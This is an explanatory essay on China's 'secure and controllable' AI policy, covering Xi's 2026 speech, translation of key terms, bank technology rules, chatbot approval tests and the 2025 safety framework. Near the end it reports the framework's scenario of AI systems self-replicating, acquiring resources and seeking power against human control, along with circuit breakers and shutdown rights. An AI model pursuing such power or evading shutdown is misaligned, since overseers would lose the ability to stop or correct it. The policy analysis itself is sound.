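# Human control, "secure and controllable" AI, and the dispute over national security

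## The 2026 speech and the words it uses

China's official policy on artificial intelligence (AI) is that AI should be "secure and controllable" and always under human control, and that no state should stretch the idea of national security to hold back AI in other states. Xi Jinping, China's president, put both principles into one paragraph of *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI Governance* (2026), his keynote address to the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. Other governments and AI companies use many of the same words, often with different meanings, and what the words mean matters in disputes over computer chips, access to AI models and the powers of regulators.

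The conference is China's biggest AI event of the year, and Xi had not attended in person before. Sheehan (2026), in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, called the address his most in-depth discussion of AI to date. Xi made his fullest earlier remarks at closed study sessions of the Politburo, a leadership body of the Communist Party, and outsiders saw only summaries. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies pointed this out in DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of specialists' comments on the conference. The full text of the July speech is public in Chinese and in official English, so readers can compare the wording line by line.

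### Two claims in one paragraph

Xi offered four observations, on openness, risk, cultural diversity and global governance. He addressed both human control and national security in the observation on risk. He began by saying that AI should be "secure and controllable" and a "trusted tool for humanity". He then listed laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response as the means to prevent abuse and keep AI "always under human control". He next turned to national security, saying that countries should "in the meantime" jointly oppose "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI" and oppose any country placing its own security above that of others.

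The phrase "in the meantime" (同时, which also means "at the same time") is the only link between the demand for human control and the sentence on national security. The demand for human control is a duty that in practice falls on whoever builds or runs AI, though Xi did not say in 2026 who bears it. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which he launched in October 2023, assigns this duty to "R&D entities", the companies and laboratories that develop AI. China (2025) reprinted the Initiative and three later policy texts, in Chinese and English, in a submission to a UN commission on science and technology. The sentence on national security concerns how states treat each other, so it applies to governments rather than laboratories. A government can breach it without touching an AI system, by refusing a licence for a shipment of chips.

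A government can hold either view without the other. One might agree that AI must stay under human control and therefore decide to keep the most powerful chips from developers it does not trust. Another might resent chip restrictions but care little about how anyone controls AI. Chinese officials have themselves treated the two separately. The 2023 Initiative puts human control in a paragraph on risk testing and the objection to "unilateral coercive measures" in another, on every country's equal right to develop AI. The conference's official statement, which appeared in English as Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), repeats Xi's list of safeguards almost word for word, ends it at human control and has no sentence on overstretching. Perhaps the hosts wanted language that officials from more than 100 countries and organisations could accept.

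By contrast, state media outlet Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) reports in a single sentence that Xi stressed the need for human control and urged all sides to oppose overstretching, as though the second followed from the first. That inference needs a further premise, such as that security restrictions make AI harder to control, and Xi did not argue for one.

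The charge against other states also has two parts. The first is that they stretch the concept of national security too far. The Chinese verb is 泛化 (fanhua), roughly "to generalise" or "to make too broad". The second is that they put their own security above that of others. A state could do either without the other. It could define national security narrowly and still disregard everybody else's, or define it very broadly and grant every other state the same latitude. Xi gave no test for either fault and accused no country by name. He mentioned the United States only as the site of the Dartmouth workshop, where the idea of AI was first proposed. Zheng (2026), in *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence*, still found the challenge to American dominance unmistakable. Ng and Chan (2026), in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*, described the objection to overstretching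 as a longstanding Chinese complaint and mentioned it alongside the American-led restrictions that have kept some of the world's most advanced technologies out of China.

### What states restrict, and which agencies do it

Most of those restrictions are export controls, which legally require government permission before goods, software or technology go to certain countries, firms or people. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, writes and administers the controls that matter for AI. In China, the Ministry of Commerce runs the equivalent controls. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, instead supervises online content and AI services offered to the public.

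The controls mainly restrict compute, the processing power that developers need to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from specialised chips, which a firm can use without owning them by renting time from a cloud provider in another country. A rule that covers only hardware shipments therefore leaves a gap. In January 2025 the Commerce Department tried to close it with a framework that, as Zheng recounts, covered advanced chips, access to large-scale computing infrastructure and the weights of certain AI models. In May 2025 the next administration announced that it would rescind the framework.

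Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine how it responds. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, so that anyone can download and run it. Leading Chinese developers mostly release open-weight models, while the strongest American models are mostly closed. The Chinese company Moonshot announced its Kimi K3 model at the time of the conference. According to the company, its 2.8 trillion parameters would make it the largest open-weight model in the world. An open-weight model is not necessarily open-source, because its developer may withhold the training data and code. A frontier model, open or closed, is one of the most capable at a given time, so the models that qualify change from month to month.

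These differences affect both of Xi's claims. A government can stop a chip at the border, and a company can cut off a customer of a closed model, but neither can recall weights that thousands of people have already copied. If AI must always be under human control, it is also unclear who must control a model that runs on a stranger's computer, outside the control of the firm that trained it.

### Anquan: safety, security or both

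The Chinese phrase behind "secure and controllable" is 安全可控 (anquan kekong). Its first half, 安全, has no single English equivalent. Translators at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explain in *Cybersecurity Technology*, their version of a draft Chinese standard on labelling training data, that 安全 covers both safety, which is protection from accidental harm, and security, which is protection from deliberate harm. English-language policy debate often treats safety as work for engineers who worry about a model's errors and security as work for people who worry about spies and saboteurs.

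Competent translators differ on whether to use "safety" or "security". The Chinese drafters of a national standard for generative AI services used "security" in its English title. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation of the final text, uses "safety" instead, because its editors judged that the drafters were mainly discussing accidents and unforeseen problems. It keeps "security" for the passages on vulnerabilities in code, where the danger is an attacker.

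Official translations of China's AI diplomacy vary just as much. The table compares Xi's address with the texts in China's UN submission, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, and a readout of the Shanghai ceremony from the Chinese Consulate General in Chicago, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony of the 2026 World AI Conference* (2026). The People's Daily published the Chinese text of that readout on the same page as the speech, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026).

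| Chinese | Where it occurs | Official English |
|---|---|---|
| 安全可控 | Action plan, July 2025 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs) | "safety and controllability" |
| 安全可控 | Speech, July 2026 (Xi) | "secure and controllable" |
| 安全可控 | Readout of the ceremony, July 2026 (Chinese Consulate General in Chicago) | "safety and security, and controllability" |
| 安全、可靠、可控 | Speech, July 2026 (Xi) | "safe, secure and controllable" |
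| 安全性、可靠性、可控性、公平性 | Initiative, October 2023 (China) | "more secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable" |
| 安全性、可靠性、可控性、公平性 | Shanghai Declaration, July 2024 (China) | "safety, reliability, controllability and fairness" |

The Chinese term stayed the same while its English translation changed from "security" to "safety" in 2024 and back to "security" in 2026, so the English alone is not evidence of a change in policy. The English version of the speech also says "safe, secure and controllable", although the middle term in Chinese is 可靠, "reliable". The translator either used both "safe" and "secure" for 安全, which can mean either, and omitted 可靠, or considered "secure" close enough to "reliable".

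In one place, the official English translation changes Xi's message. He told the conference that China gives equal weight to development and 安全 (发展和安全并重), a stock formula which the English text of the 2023 Initiative translates faithfully, with "equal emphasis". In the official translation of the 2026 speech, China lays "great emphasis on safety and security in AI development", which drops the balance and sounds like a promise of caution. Elsewhere the choice of word affects only the tone. Xi asked how 安全 can be ensured when algorithms take part in decisions, and either "security" or "safety" reads naturally there. The official translation uses "security", while *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance System* (2026), an unofficial translation that the newsletter Sinocism edited from a draft by the AI model Claude, uses "safety".

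The official choice of "secure" preserves the original's repetition of 安全. The Chinese paragraph on risk uses the word five times: in the opening phrase, in the "line of security" that safeguards should strengthen, in "national security", and twice in the contrast between one country's security and another's. A Chinese reader therefore sees the same word for what AI policy should protect and what states are accused of abusing. "Safe and controllable" would have hidden this. Because Chinese uses one word for both, it also has no ready way to distinguish an AI safety measure from an AI security measure, a distinction American and European officials sometimes use to defend a restriction.

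The ambiguity can also make Chinese and Western concerns look more alike than they are. Some Western observers have read the growing attention to 人工智能安全, usually translated as "AI safety", as a sign that China fears the same things they do. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, wrote that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) urged caution, and cited a safety pledge that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and other Chinese firms signed in December 2024 as an example of imagined convergence. The shared English term is weak evidence of shared concerns, so a reader has to check which dangers a given document lists.

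### Kekong: controllable by whom?

可控 (kekong) is easier to translate but just as hard to interpret. It combines 可, "can be", and 控, "control", so "controllable" is a fair match. The vagueness is already in the Chinese, which, like the English, doesn't specify who has control or over which part of the thing.

Usage does not settle what "controllable" means. Arcesati, in her comments for DigiChina, observed that control in Chinese AI policy may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. In telecommunications, the last meaning is the older one. Brookings' *China as a "Cyber Great Power"* (2021) describes leaders at the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology who held that foreign networks tend not to be controllable, and that China must therefore build its own "independent and controllable" networks. In this sense, whether a network is controllable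 depends on who supplied it, not on how reliably it behaves. The 2026 Chair's Statement also applies the word to data, which should be manageable, controllable and traceable.

The longer phrase in Xi's speech, 始终处于人类控制之下, "always under human control", narrows this a little. 人类 means humankind rather than a particular person, so the contrast is with machines, but the phrase doesn't specify which humans should have control. Control by an engineer with an off switch would satisfy it, and so would control by a ministry that decides what a chatbot may discuss. Near the end of the speech, Xi used a third word from the same root, 失控, "loss of control". Specialists' readings of it range from systems that merely misbehave, as Arcesati suggests, to AI that escapes human control altogether, as in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

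### Four questions for any control clause

Because the words leave so much open, a reader of a control clause in a speech, law or treaty needs to ask who has control, what they control, which danger the control is meant to guard against, and who enforces the requirement.

The party in control may be a user, the firm that trained the model, a regulator, a ruling party or humanity at large, and their aims can conflict. A company that obeys its regulator may have to override its user. The thing being controlled may be a system's behaviour, the content it produces, the data that went into it, the supplier of its parts or who can buy it. An export control is also a form of control, but over the movement of goods, and it can succeed completely without making the AI on either side of the border any more predictable.

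Xi said more about danger than about the other points. He spoke of abuse, malicious use, and "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险). The Chair's Statement uses the same Chinese terms in its paragraph on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, to distinguish the security built into an agent from the risks that arise when people apply it. An inherent risk, then, is one that comes from the technology itself, and Arcesati took the distinction as a possible hint that Xi worries about flaws in the design of models. The distinction matters because screening customers may stop a criminal from using a model but does nothing about a model that goes wrong for an honest user.

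Enforcement gets the least attention. Xi called for laws and for monitoring and response systems without assigning them to anyone. The Chair's Statement says leading AI companies "should" equip their large models with guardrails but gives no body the task of checking. Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo, two analysts who attended the conference, said in Sinica Podcast's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026, Xi's AI Speech* (2026) that it remains unclear whether AI safety in China belongs to the Cyberspace Administration, the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning agency) or some new body. They said responsibility is unsettled in the American system too. American chip controls do have an enforcer, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which can refuse a licence and penalise a firm that ships without one.

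## Control over suppliers and over content

Chinese regulators were using the phrase "secure and controllable" years before there were chatbots to regulate. The bank regulator applied it to the technology that Chinese banks bought, because a supplier might spy on its customers or stop serving them. The internet regulator has since set up a system for controlling what AI services tell the public. These concerns about suppliers and content still shape how Chinese officials judge AI products, and they are unrelated to the concern that an AI system might escape its makers' control.

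### The bank rules of 2014

In September 2014 the China Banking Regulatory Commission and three other government bodies told banks to make at least 75% of their information technology "secure and controllable" by 2019. According to KPMG's *Cyber Security and the Impact on Banks in China* (2015), each bank had to raise its share by at least 15% a year from 2015 and spend at least 5% of its annual IT budget on research into such technology. The 15% presumably meant percentage points, since five annual increases of 15 points make 75.

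Technology qualified if it met a bank's security needs and kept three kinds of risk under control. Chen, Han and Zhang, lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, described these risks. Technology risk includes a bank losing the ability to identify and monitor weaknesses in the products it uses. Outsourcing risk covers lost skills, interrupted business and leaks when outsiders do the work. Supply chain risk is the chance that repairs, support or upgrades stop because of failed deliveries or intellectual property restrictions. In principle, a foreign product could meet the requirements for all three.

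The detailed guide that the bank regulator and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued in December introduced nationality as a criterion. Its catalogue divided banks' technology into 10 categories and 68 subcategories, each with its own requirements. The law firm Pinsent Masons, drawing on press reports, listed some of the quotas for new purchases: all desktop computers, at least half of antivirus software and at least 10% of software generally. The list also included air conditioning for machine rooms, at 80%. Concern about spying doesn't easily explain that quota, but a bank's need for spare parts might.

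In a trade-law analysis for National Chengchi University in Taiwan, Chen Li-ling (2015) found a quota of 100% for firewalls. Firewalls and wireless network equipment also had to have "indigenous intellectual property", meaning rights that Chinese citizens or organisations own or effectively control. Suppliers could not tell how an inspector would decide this. It might depend on who wrote the code, where they wrote it or where they registered the rights. Suppliers of most products also needed a research and service centre in China, and for some products they had to file the source code with the regulator.

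Some of these demands make sense as security measures. An inspector who has the source code can look for hidden functions, and a local service centre can keep a system running if the supplier's head office stops providing support. The ownership rule is harder to defend, because Chinese ownership does not make a badly written firewall any better at protecting a bank.

The regulator relaxed some of its requirements on 12 February 2015. According to KPMG, it made the source-code requirement negotiable, eased the demand to share intellectual property and told banks they did not necessarily have to consider a product's nationality. But it also wanted banks to report in a self-assessment which countries their equipment's manufacturers came from, so a bank's managers could reasonably conclude that nationality still mattered.

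### The protests and the suspension

Foreign governments and companies objected at once. According to Akin Gump's *USTR Report Highlights Trade Concerns with China's Banking Opinions* (2015), the Office of the US Trade Representative read the rules as requiring Chinese-owned intellectual property, research in China and disclosure of source code. In *Joint EU Industry Letter China Banking Regulation*, the German industry association Bitkom expected the rules to shut almost all foreign companies out of the market. In April 2015, a group of 31 American, European and Japanese trade associations asked the Communist Party's leading group on cyberspace to halt the rules, according to Macau Daily Times' *Trade groups urge China to suspend rules on foreign technology* (2015). They argued that the rules discriminated against foreign companies and left Chinese companies with fewer ways to protect themselves.

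The United States took the matter to committees of the World Trade Organization (WTO). According to Chen Li-ling, American officials did not dispute China's right to make its banks more secure, but said the measures would severely restrict foreign technology and favour Chinese suppliers. China answered that rapid changes in technology and finance made stronger safeguards necessary in the public interest, and that its measures followed international practice. Xi's 2026 complaint about overstretching is much like the American one, with the two countries' roles reversed.

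Chen Li-ling also pointed out a legal weakness in any appeal to national security. Chinese law tasks the bank regulator with keeping banks sound and preserving public confidence in them. It was uncertain whether a trade panel would treat that as a matter of national security, and no earlier case had settled whether financial security counts as a legitimate aim in its own right.

The bank regulator and the ministry suspended the guide in a notice dated 13 April 2015. According to *CBRC "Secure & Controllable" Guidelines Officially Suspended*, by USITO, an American technology trade group in Beijing, a senior official of the Cyberspace Administration said parts of the guide were out of line with China's national principles and positions. Foreign pressure was probably only part of the reason for the suspension. The notice mentioned objections from financial institutions, and The Star's *China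 suspends bank-technology rules that sparked backlash* (2015) cited analysts who thought that key opposition had come from Chinese banks, which ran critical operations on IBM servers and Oracle databases.

Officials suspended the guide but kept its aim. Pinsent Masons repeated the bank regulator's statement to the Financial Times that promoting information security in banking was "completely necessary". Later in 2015, the regulator consulted Western companies on a new version, according to Pinsent Masons' *China re-starts banking technology discussions*. By September the foreign associations had written again, in SIFMA's *Comments on CBRC Draft Regulations Affecting Technology Purchases* (2015).

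The best evidence for the charge of protectionism is an article by Wang Yonghong, who ran the Chinese central bank's science and technology department. He published it while the guide was suspended and called for the guide's main features to return. USITO's *PBoC Official Advocates for Resuming "Secure & Controllable" Requirements in Financial Sector* reports that he explicitly linked "secure and controllable" technology to local products and proposed supporting local industry by tolerating lower quality and security defects in the near term. That would make banks less secure for a time in exchange for more control over their suppliers.

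Wang also argued on security grounds that American products were full of back doors, or hidden means of access, because of CALEA, the American law that requires telecommunications companies to make wiretaps possible. If he was right, a Chinese bank might sensibly prefer a clumsy local product to an excellent one that a foreign government could access. But this argument depends on what American law requires of suppliers, so it would not justify a ban on suppliers from Finland, for example.

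### "Secure and controllable" in law

The phrase soon moved from one regulator's guidance into national legislation. Article 25 of the National Security Law, which the legislature passed on 1 July 2015, requires the state to achieve the "security and controllability" of core network and information technologies, critical infrastructure, and important information systems and data. According to DigiChina's English translation, *National Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015), the same article also requires the state to stop hacking, the theft of secrets and the spread of "unlawful or harmful information". The article therefore treats both the supplier of a server and the content of a web page as matters of national security.

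Article 25 has no definition of "controllable", and foreign governments kept asking for one. At a WTO meeting in June 2016 they turned to draft rules that told insurance companies to prefer "secure and controllable" equipment. The European Union feared that only domestic products with domestic technology would qualify. American officials acknowledged that the drafters had dropped a demand for "indigenous R&D", but said buyers were already playing safe by choosing Chinese goods. Canada's representative argued that the approach would make Chinese networks less secure. WTO's *Minutes of the Meeting of 15-16 June 2016* (2016) also record China's reply, which set three conditions:

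- Nobody should control the user's information system remotely without the user's knowledge.
- Nobody should obtain the user's data without prior consent.
- The supplier should not stop its services without a justifiable reason.

All three protect the customer and none mentions nationality, so on this reading an American server could qualify and a Chinese one could fail. The Chinese representative added that the requirements did not discriminate against foreign products and that China had not invented the term. The representative did not explain who would check a product, what evidence they would accept, or whether a foreign government's order to cut off a customer would count as a "justifiable reason".

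Legislators chose a different term for the Cybersecurity Law of 2016. According to the legislature's account in DigiChina's *The Situation of the Revision of the Cybersecurity Law (Draft)*, they added the promotion of "secure and trustworthy" (安全可信) network products to the second draft after calls for more support for reliable products. Lawyers at Hogan Lovells, who translated the term as "secure and reliable", noted that the draft did not define it and that it resembled the language of the earlier technology guidelines. The European Chamber of Commerce in China complained that companies now had to work out how it differed from "secure and controllable", "indigenous and controllable" and other unclear terms in Chinese policy documents.

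The change looks mostly cosmetic, since the law's practical demands on suppliers resemble the three conditions from the WTO meeting. CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation that includes the October 2025 amendments, keeps the phrase "secure and trustworthy" in Article 17. Article 24 bans suppliers from installing malicious programs and from ending security maintenance early, and requires them to get consent before a product collects users' information. These duties apply to both Chinese and foreign suppliers.

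### The national standard for controllable products

The Chamber had noticed that TC260, a national standards committee, was developing a method for rating how controllable a product is. The result was GB/T 36630-2018, a five-part standard. The first part sets out general principles, and the others cover processors, operating systems, office software and general-purpose computers. The standard defines a secure and controllable product as one that does not harm three rights of its user.

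The user's right over data means a supplier must not use its position to take information the user has not agreed to share. The right to control the product means the supplier must not secretly operate or interfere with the user's system. The right of choice means the supplier must not exploit the user's dependence on it, for example by withholding support to force an upgrade. The first two rights closely match what China's representative had told the WTO. The right of choice goes further than his condition on stopping services, because a supplier can exploit a dependent customer without stopping service.

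The letters GB/T mark a standard as formally voluntary. A buyer can still require it in a tender, and a state-owned buyer may feel it has little choice but to do so.

### "Independent and controllable"

A second phrase, 自主可控 (zizhu kekong), "independent and controllable", sets a different requirement. 自主 means "one's own" or "self-directed", and in technology policy it usually means that Chinese organisations can make the product themselves. The National Security Law uses both phrases. Article 24 promotes "indigenous, controllable" advanced technologies, and Article 25 aims to make networks and data secure and controllable. A foreign processor with a clean design and a dependable supplier might meet Article 25's aim, but it would not advance Article 24's.

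Xi made a similar distinction in a 2016 speech on cybersecurity. In the passage that Brookings translated, he sorted new technologies into those China could bring in if they were "safe and controllable", those it could absorb and improve on, those it could develop with others, and those it had to invent alone. This left room for foreign technology, but in the same speech he said China's biggest "hidden danger" was that others controlled its core technology, and he compared an internet company that relies on foreign components to a house built on someone else's foundation.

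China's worry about depending on foreign technology predates Xi's presidency. The Center for Strategic Translation's *Safeguard Technological Security* (2025) quotes a 2006 State Council plan, which stated that China could not buy the core technologies most important to its economy and security. Officials at the time still expected Chinese firms to learn by trading with the rest of the world, but that confidence faded in the 2010s. The Center judges that American export controls then confirmed the fear of dependence.

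Those controls also make the two phrases harder to distinguish. Even a company that opens its code to inspectors cannot promise to keep supplying a customer if its own government forbids it. Once such a ban is realistic, an official who takes supply chain risk seriously has a reason to rate every American product lower, however well made. A test with no nationality criterion can then give nearly the same results as a rule to buy Chinese.

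### The H20 inquiry

The Cyberspace Administration's questioning of Nvidia shows the difficulty. The H20 is an AI chip that Nvidia made less powerful so that it could be sold in China under American export rules. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia said Washington would license sales again, the regulator summoned the company's representatives to explain alleged back-door risks in the chip and hand over supporting documents.

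The regulator's first reason was that American lawmakers had called for exported advanced chips to carry tracking and location functions. Its second was that American AI experts had, it said, revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It published no evidence that the H20 could be tracked or shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors for remote access or control.

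China's three conditions from 2016 closely fit the allegations. A chip that reports its location without the owner's consent fails the condition on data. One that somebody else can switch off fails the condition on remote control, and probably the one on stopping services too. If the functions existed, a Chinese cloud company would have good reason to object, as an American one would if a Chinese supplier had installed them. Given the proposals in Washington, the regulator also had reason to ask about this chip, even without proof that it had such functions.

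If Nvidia could have satisfied the regulator by submitting its designs for inspection, the inquiry was about controllability, a standard that a foreign supplier could meet. If no evidence would have been enough, it was about independence, and the regulator was in effect asking for Chinese chips. The public record does not show which was the case. An honest inspector and a protectionist one might both refuse to clear a modern processor, because it is very hard to prove that something so complicated has no hidden function. The inquiry came just as sales were about to resume, which suited China's chipmakers, but that was also when the question became urgent for buyers.

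### How control over content reached AI

Control over content has a different history. In the late 2010s the Ministry of Science and Technology led AI policy, and the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, had a minor role. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) traces how the regulator took a central role after 2020. Recommendation algorithms determined what hundreds of millions of people read and watched, and a personalised feed could hide the party's chosen headlines. Rules that took effect in March 2022 required such algorithms to promote "positive energy", a demand too vague to enforce. The rules also created a register of algorithms, which proved more useful to the regulator.

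ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and showed that Chinese developers had fallen behind. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration published a draft regulation requiring training data and outputs to be true and accurate, a standard that Singer and Sheehan call effectively impossible to meet. Chinese scholars proposed specific changes, and companies, particularly Baidu, lobbied quietly. The final Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, published in July 2023, reflected many of their suggestions. The measures required developers to take effective steps to improve the quality of their data, instead of demanding results that no language model could guarantee.

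### How a public chatbot gets approval

The Measures cover services that produce text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. A company that uses a model only internally, or a laboratory that has not released its model, does not need approval. The stricter procedure applies to services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice include almost any general chatbot.

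Approval begins with a security assessment, in which the provider, or a firm it hires, checks the training data, the model's answers and the safeguards around the service. The provider then submits the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, along with its user agreement, its rules for data labelers, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Officials there review the file and try the model through a test account. If they are satisfied, they send the application to the national office in Beijing, which does its own review and adds approved services to a public list. A company that builds an app on a listed model usually only has to register the app locally.

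The provider of a public chatbot has to wait for officials to accept its file before launching it. This makes the process more like a licence, although its official name, "filing" (备案), suggests that a company only informs the government.

The tests come from the national standard whose English title gave translators trouble, GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025. It builds on a technical document that TC260 issued in early 2024. The committee is close to the regulator that relies on its work: a conference agenda from SESEC (2026), which represents European standards bodies in China, lists its chairman in March 2026 as Wang Jingtao, a deputy director of the Cyberspace Administration. The main figures are these:

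| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Answers to questions about the listed risks | 1,000 questions, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions, from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 300 questions, from a bank of at least 500 | No more than 5% refused |

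The 90% pass rate allows one answer in ten to fail, whereas the April 2023 draft required perfection. Under the requirement in the last row, a developer cannot pass with a chatbot that declines or deflects every awkward question, because the test questions must cover China's political system, beliefs, culture and history. The developer therefore has to train the model to recognize which questions on these subjects to answer and to answer them acceptably.

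### Which risks are political

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. It classes eight as violations of "core socialist values". These include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the country's image and promoting separatism, but also terrorism, violence and pornography, which most governments restrict in some form. Nine are forms of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, sex, age or health. Five concern business, including stolen trade secrets and breaches of intellectual property, and seven concern personal rights such as privacy and reputation.

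Of the 31 risks, an engineer would recognise only two as faults in the model. One is badly inaccurate content, and the other is content that is unreliable or useless to the person asking. Both apply to services with special security needs, such as medical advice. The standard deals separately with weaknesses in software and training systems, which are not among the risks that the test questions cover. None of the 31 is about a model acting outside its operators' control.

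The question bank also gives more weight to socialist values and discrimination than to other risks. It must contain at least 50 questions for each risk in those two groups and at least 20 for each of the rest. That makes a minimum of 400 questions on socialist values and 40 on accuracy and reliability. The questions that a model should refuse also all come from those two groups, so a developer preparing for approval will concentrate its effort there.

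### Censorship, public order and protection

Critics see the content rules as a tool of censorship, which is hard to dispute for the political items. A company cannot lawfully offer the Chinese public a chatbot that argues for replacing the political system, however accurate or well engineered it is. Singer and Sheehan conclude that the rules of the early 2020s made content control the top priority of Chinese AI governance, ahead of the safety and ethical concerns then emerging in the West. They add that censorship and other rules kept major Western competitors out of the home market, which helped Chinese firms grow quickly. Content controls can therefore protect domestic industry as effectively as a quota for domestic firewalls.

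The official answer is that AI services must keep the same public order as everyone else online. This accurately describes the law. Article 13 of the Cybersecurity Law, in CSET's translation, bars anyone using a network from inciting subversion or separatism, advocating terrorism or ethnic hatred, or spreading pornography or false information that disrupts social order. Most of the items in the first group in the AI standard repeat that list. The drafters extended an existing system of censorship to a new product, so one's view of the standard's legitimacy depends mainly on one's view of that system. The items on privacy, discrimination and trade secrets can be justified without it, and many democracies regulate the same subjects.

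Officials justify control over suppliers by citing China's dependence on foreign technology and a state's right to protect itself. In March 2015, President Obama criticised a draft counter-terrorism law that would have made technology firms hand over passcodes. The Foreign Ministry's spokeswoman called such rules "beyond any reproach", according to China Daily's *China defends new cybersecurity rules* (2015). She went too far, since a state can use a real danger to justify an excessive rule, and the Chinese authorities suspended the bank guide a few weeks later. But dependence was a real danger, because foreign suppliers and their governments could cut Chinese customers off, as the US government later did.

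The 2023 revision also shows that Chinese officials will relax control over content when its drawbacks are too great. Singer and Sheehan find that leaders loosen the rules when they think China is behind in technology and tighten them when they feel strong. The tests apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so a person abroad can download the weights of a Chinese model and retrain it to answer the questions that its developer trained it to refuse.

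## Keeping AI under human control in Chinese policy

China's chatbot standard does not cover the risk that operators could lose the ability to direct or stop an AI system. Officials and their advisers have addressed it in other documents, mostly plans, principles and guidelines. Their wording has become much more specific since 2017, but none of these documents sets a fine for a developer that loses control of its model.

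### From controllable development to human control

The State Council, China's cabinet, published its plan for a new generation of AI in July 2017. The main aim was growth, and China was to become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. The State Council made safety a condition of that growth, instructing officials to "minimize risk, and ensure the safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI", in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017).

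The aim was therefore to control how AI developed, which is a concern for planners. To keep AI "secure and controllable", officials were to watch its effects on employment in the near term and on social ethics in the long term. They were also to set up an early-warning mechanism, which Xi was still calling for in 2026, and to promote international study of "robot alienation", a phrase that was left unexplained.

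Two years later a government-appointed expert committee applied the word to AI systems themselves. The fifth of its eight governance principles is headed "Secure/safe and controllable" in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), which gives both English words for 安全. Under this principle, AI systems should "continuously improve transparency, explainability, reliability, and controllability" and gradually become possible to audit, supervise and trace. Controllability here is a property that engineers build in and inspectors can check. But "continuously improve" sets no minimum, so a developer could not tell from the principle whether a system was controllable enough to release.

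The same committee's ethical norms of September 2021 are the first of these documents to describe control as something people can exercise. According to CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), they give humans four rights:

- to make decisions with full autonomy
- to accept or reject a service that AI provides
- to withdraw from an interaction with AI at any time
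- to terminate an AI system's operation at any time

The next sentence reads "Ensure that AI is always under human control", almost exactly Xi's wording five years later. The norms assign the rights to "humans" in general, although different people would need different ones. Customers may refuse a service or withdraw from it, but shutting a system down is usually the operator's job, since a bank, for example, could not reasonably let any customer switch off its fraud detection. The norms also make humans "the ultimately responsible entities", so people cannot shift blame to the AI system.

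The *Global AI Governance Initiative*, issued by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in October 2023, does not include the rights of 2021. Its list of proposals, which opens with "we would like to suggest", says that R&D entities should "ensure that AI always remains under human control" and build technologies that people can review, monitor and trace. This duty covers models still being tested in a laboratory, which the 2021 rights fit badly because the models have no customers yet, but it gives customers nothing to invoke.

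### The safety framework of September 2025

The fullest Chinese treatment of the subject is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. TC260, the committee behind the chatbot standard, published it on 15 September 2025 with China's computer emergency response centre. Both bodies come under the Cyberspace Administration. Alibaba, Huawei and leading research laboratories contributed to the framework. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) counts nearly thirty risks in it, which the drafters paired with technical countermeasures.

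The second version of the framework, which appeared a year after the first, adds a principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. Jiang (2025) reported in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* that Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory thought the core aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control.

An appendix on trustworthy AI begins with human control, calling for a "human control system" at critical stages so that "humans retain the final decision-making authority". For "extreme situations", it proposes "circuit breakers and one-click control". A circuit breaker halts a system when it crosses a set limit, and one-click control presumably lets a person intervene with a single command. These would give engineers a way to implement the 2021 right to terminate a system.

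The drafters also wrote that, in an extreme situation, a sudden leap in AI's intelligence "cannot be excluded", after which systems might start "autonomously acquiring external resources, self-replicating, developing self-awareness and seeking external power" and compete with humanity for control. Software can copy itself and take over other computers without being self-aware, so a regulator who waited for signs of awareness could miss the danger.

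Some of the detail depends on the translation. According to the English text of Tsinghua CISS's bilingual *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), the framework states that developers "will be required to conduct regular testing" for loss-of-control risk. The glossary's Chinese sentence has no word for "required" and states only that developers test regularly.

Sheehan and Singer stress that the framework is not binding, and compare it to the voluntary risk framework from NIST, the American standards agency. They expect China to turn its version into binding rules much faster. Four months after the first framework, TC260 published a draft list of the standards needed to carry it out. Some of these, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect. Ten days after the second framework, the committee invited organisations to help write a standard for grading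 risks. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists five grades, from low to extremely serious, which depend on how intelligent a system is, and where and how widely people use it.

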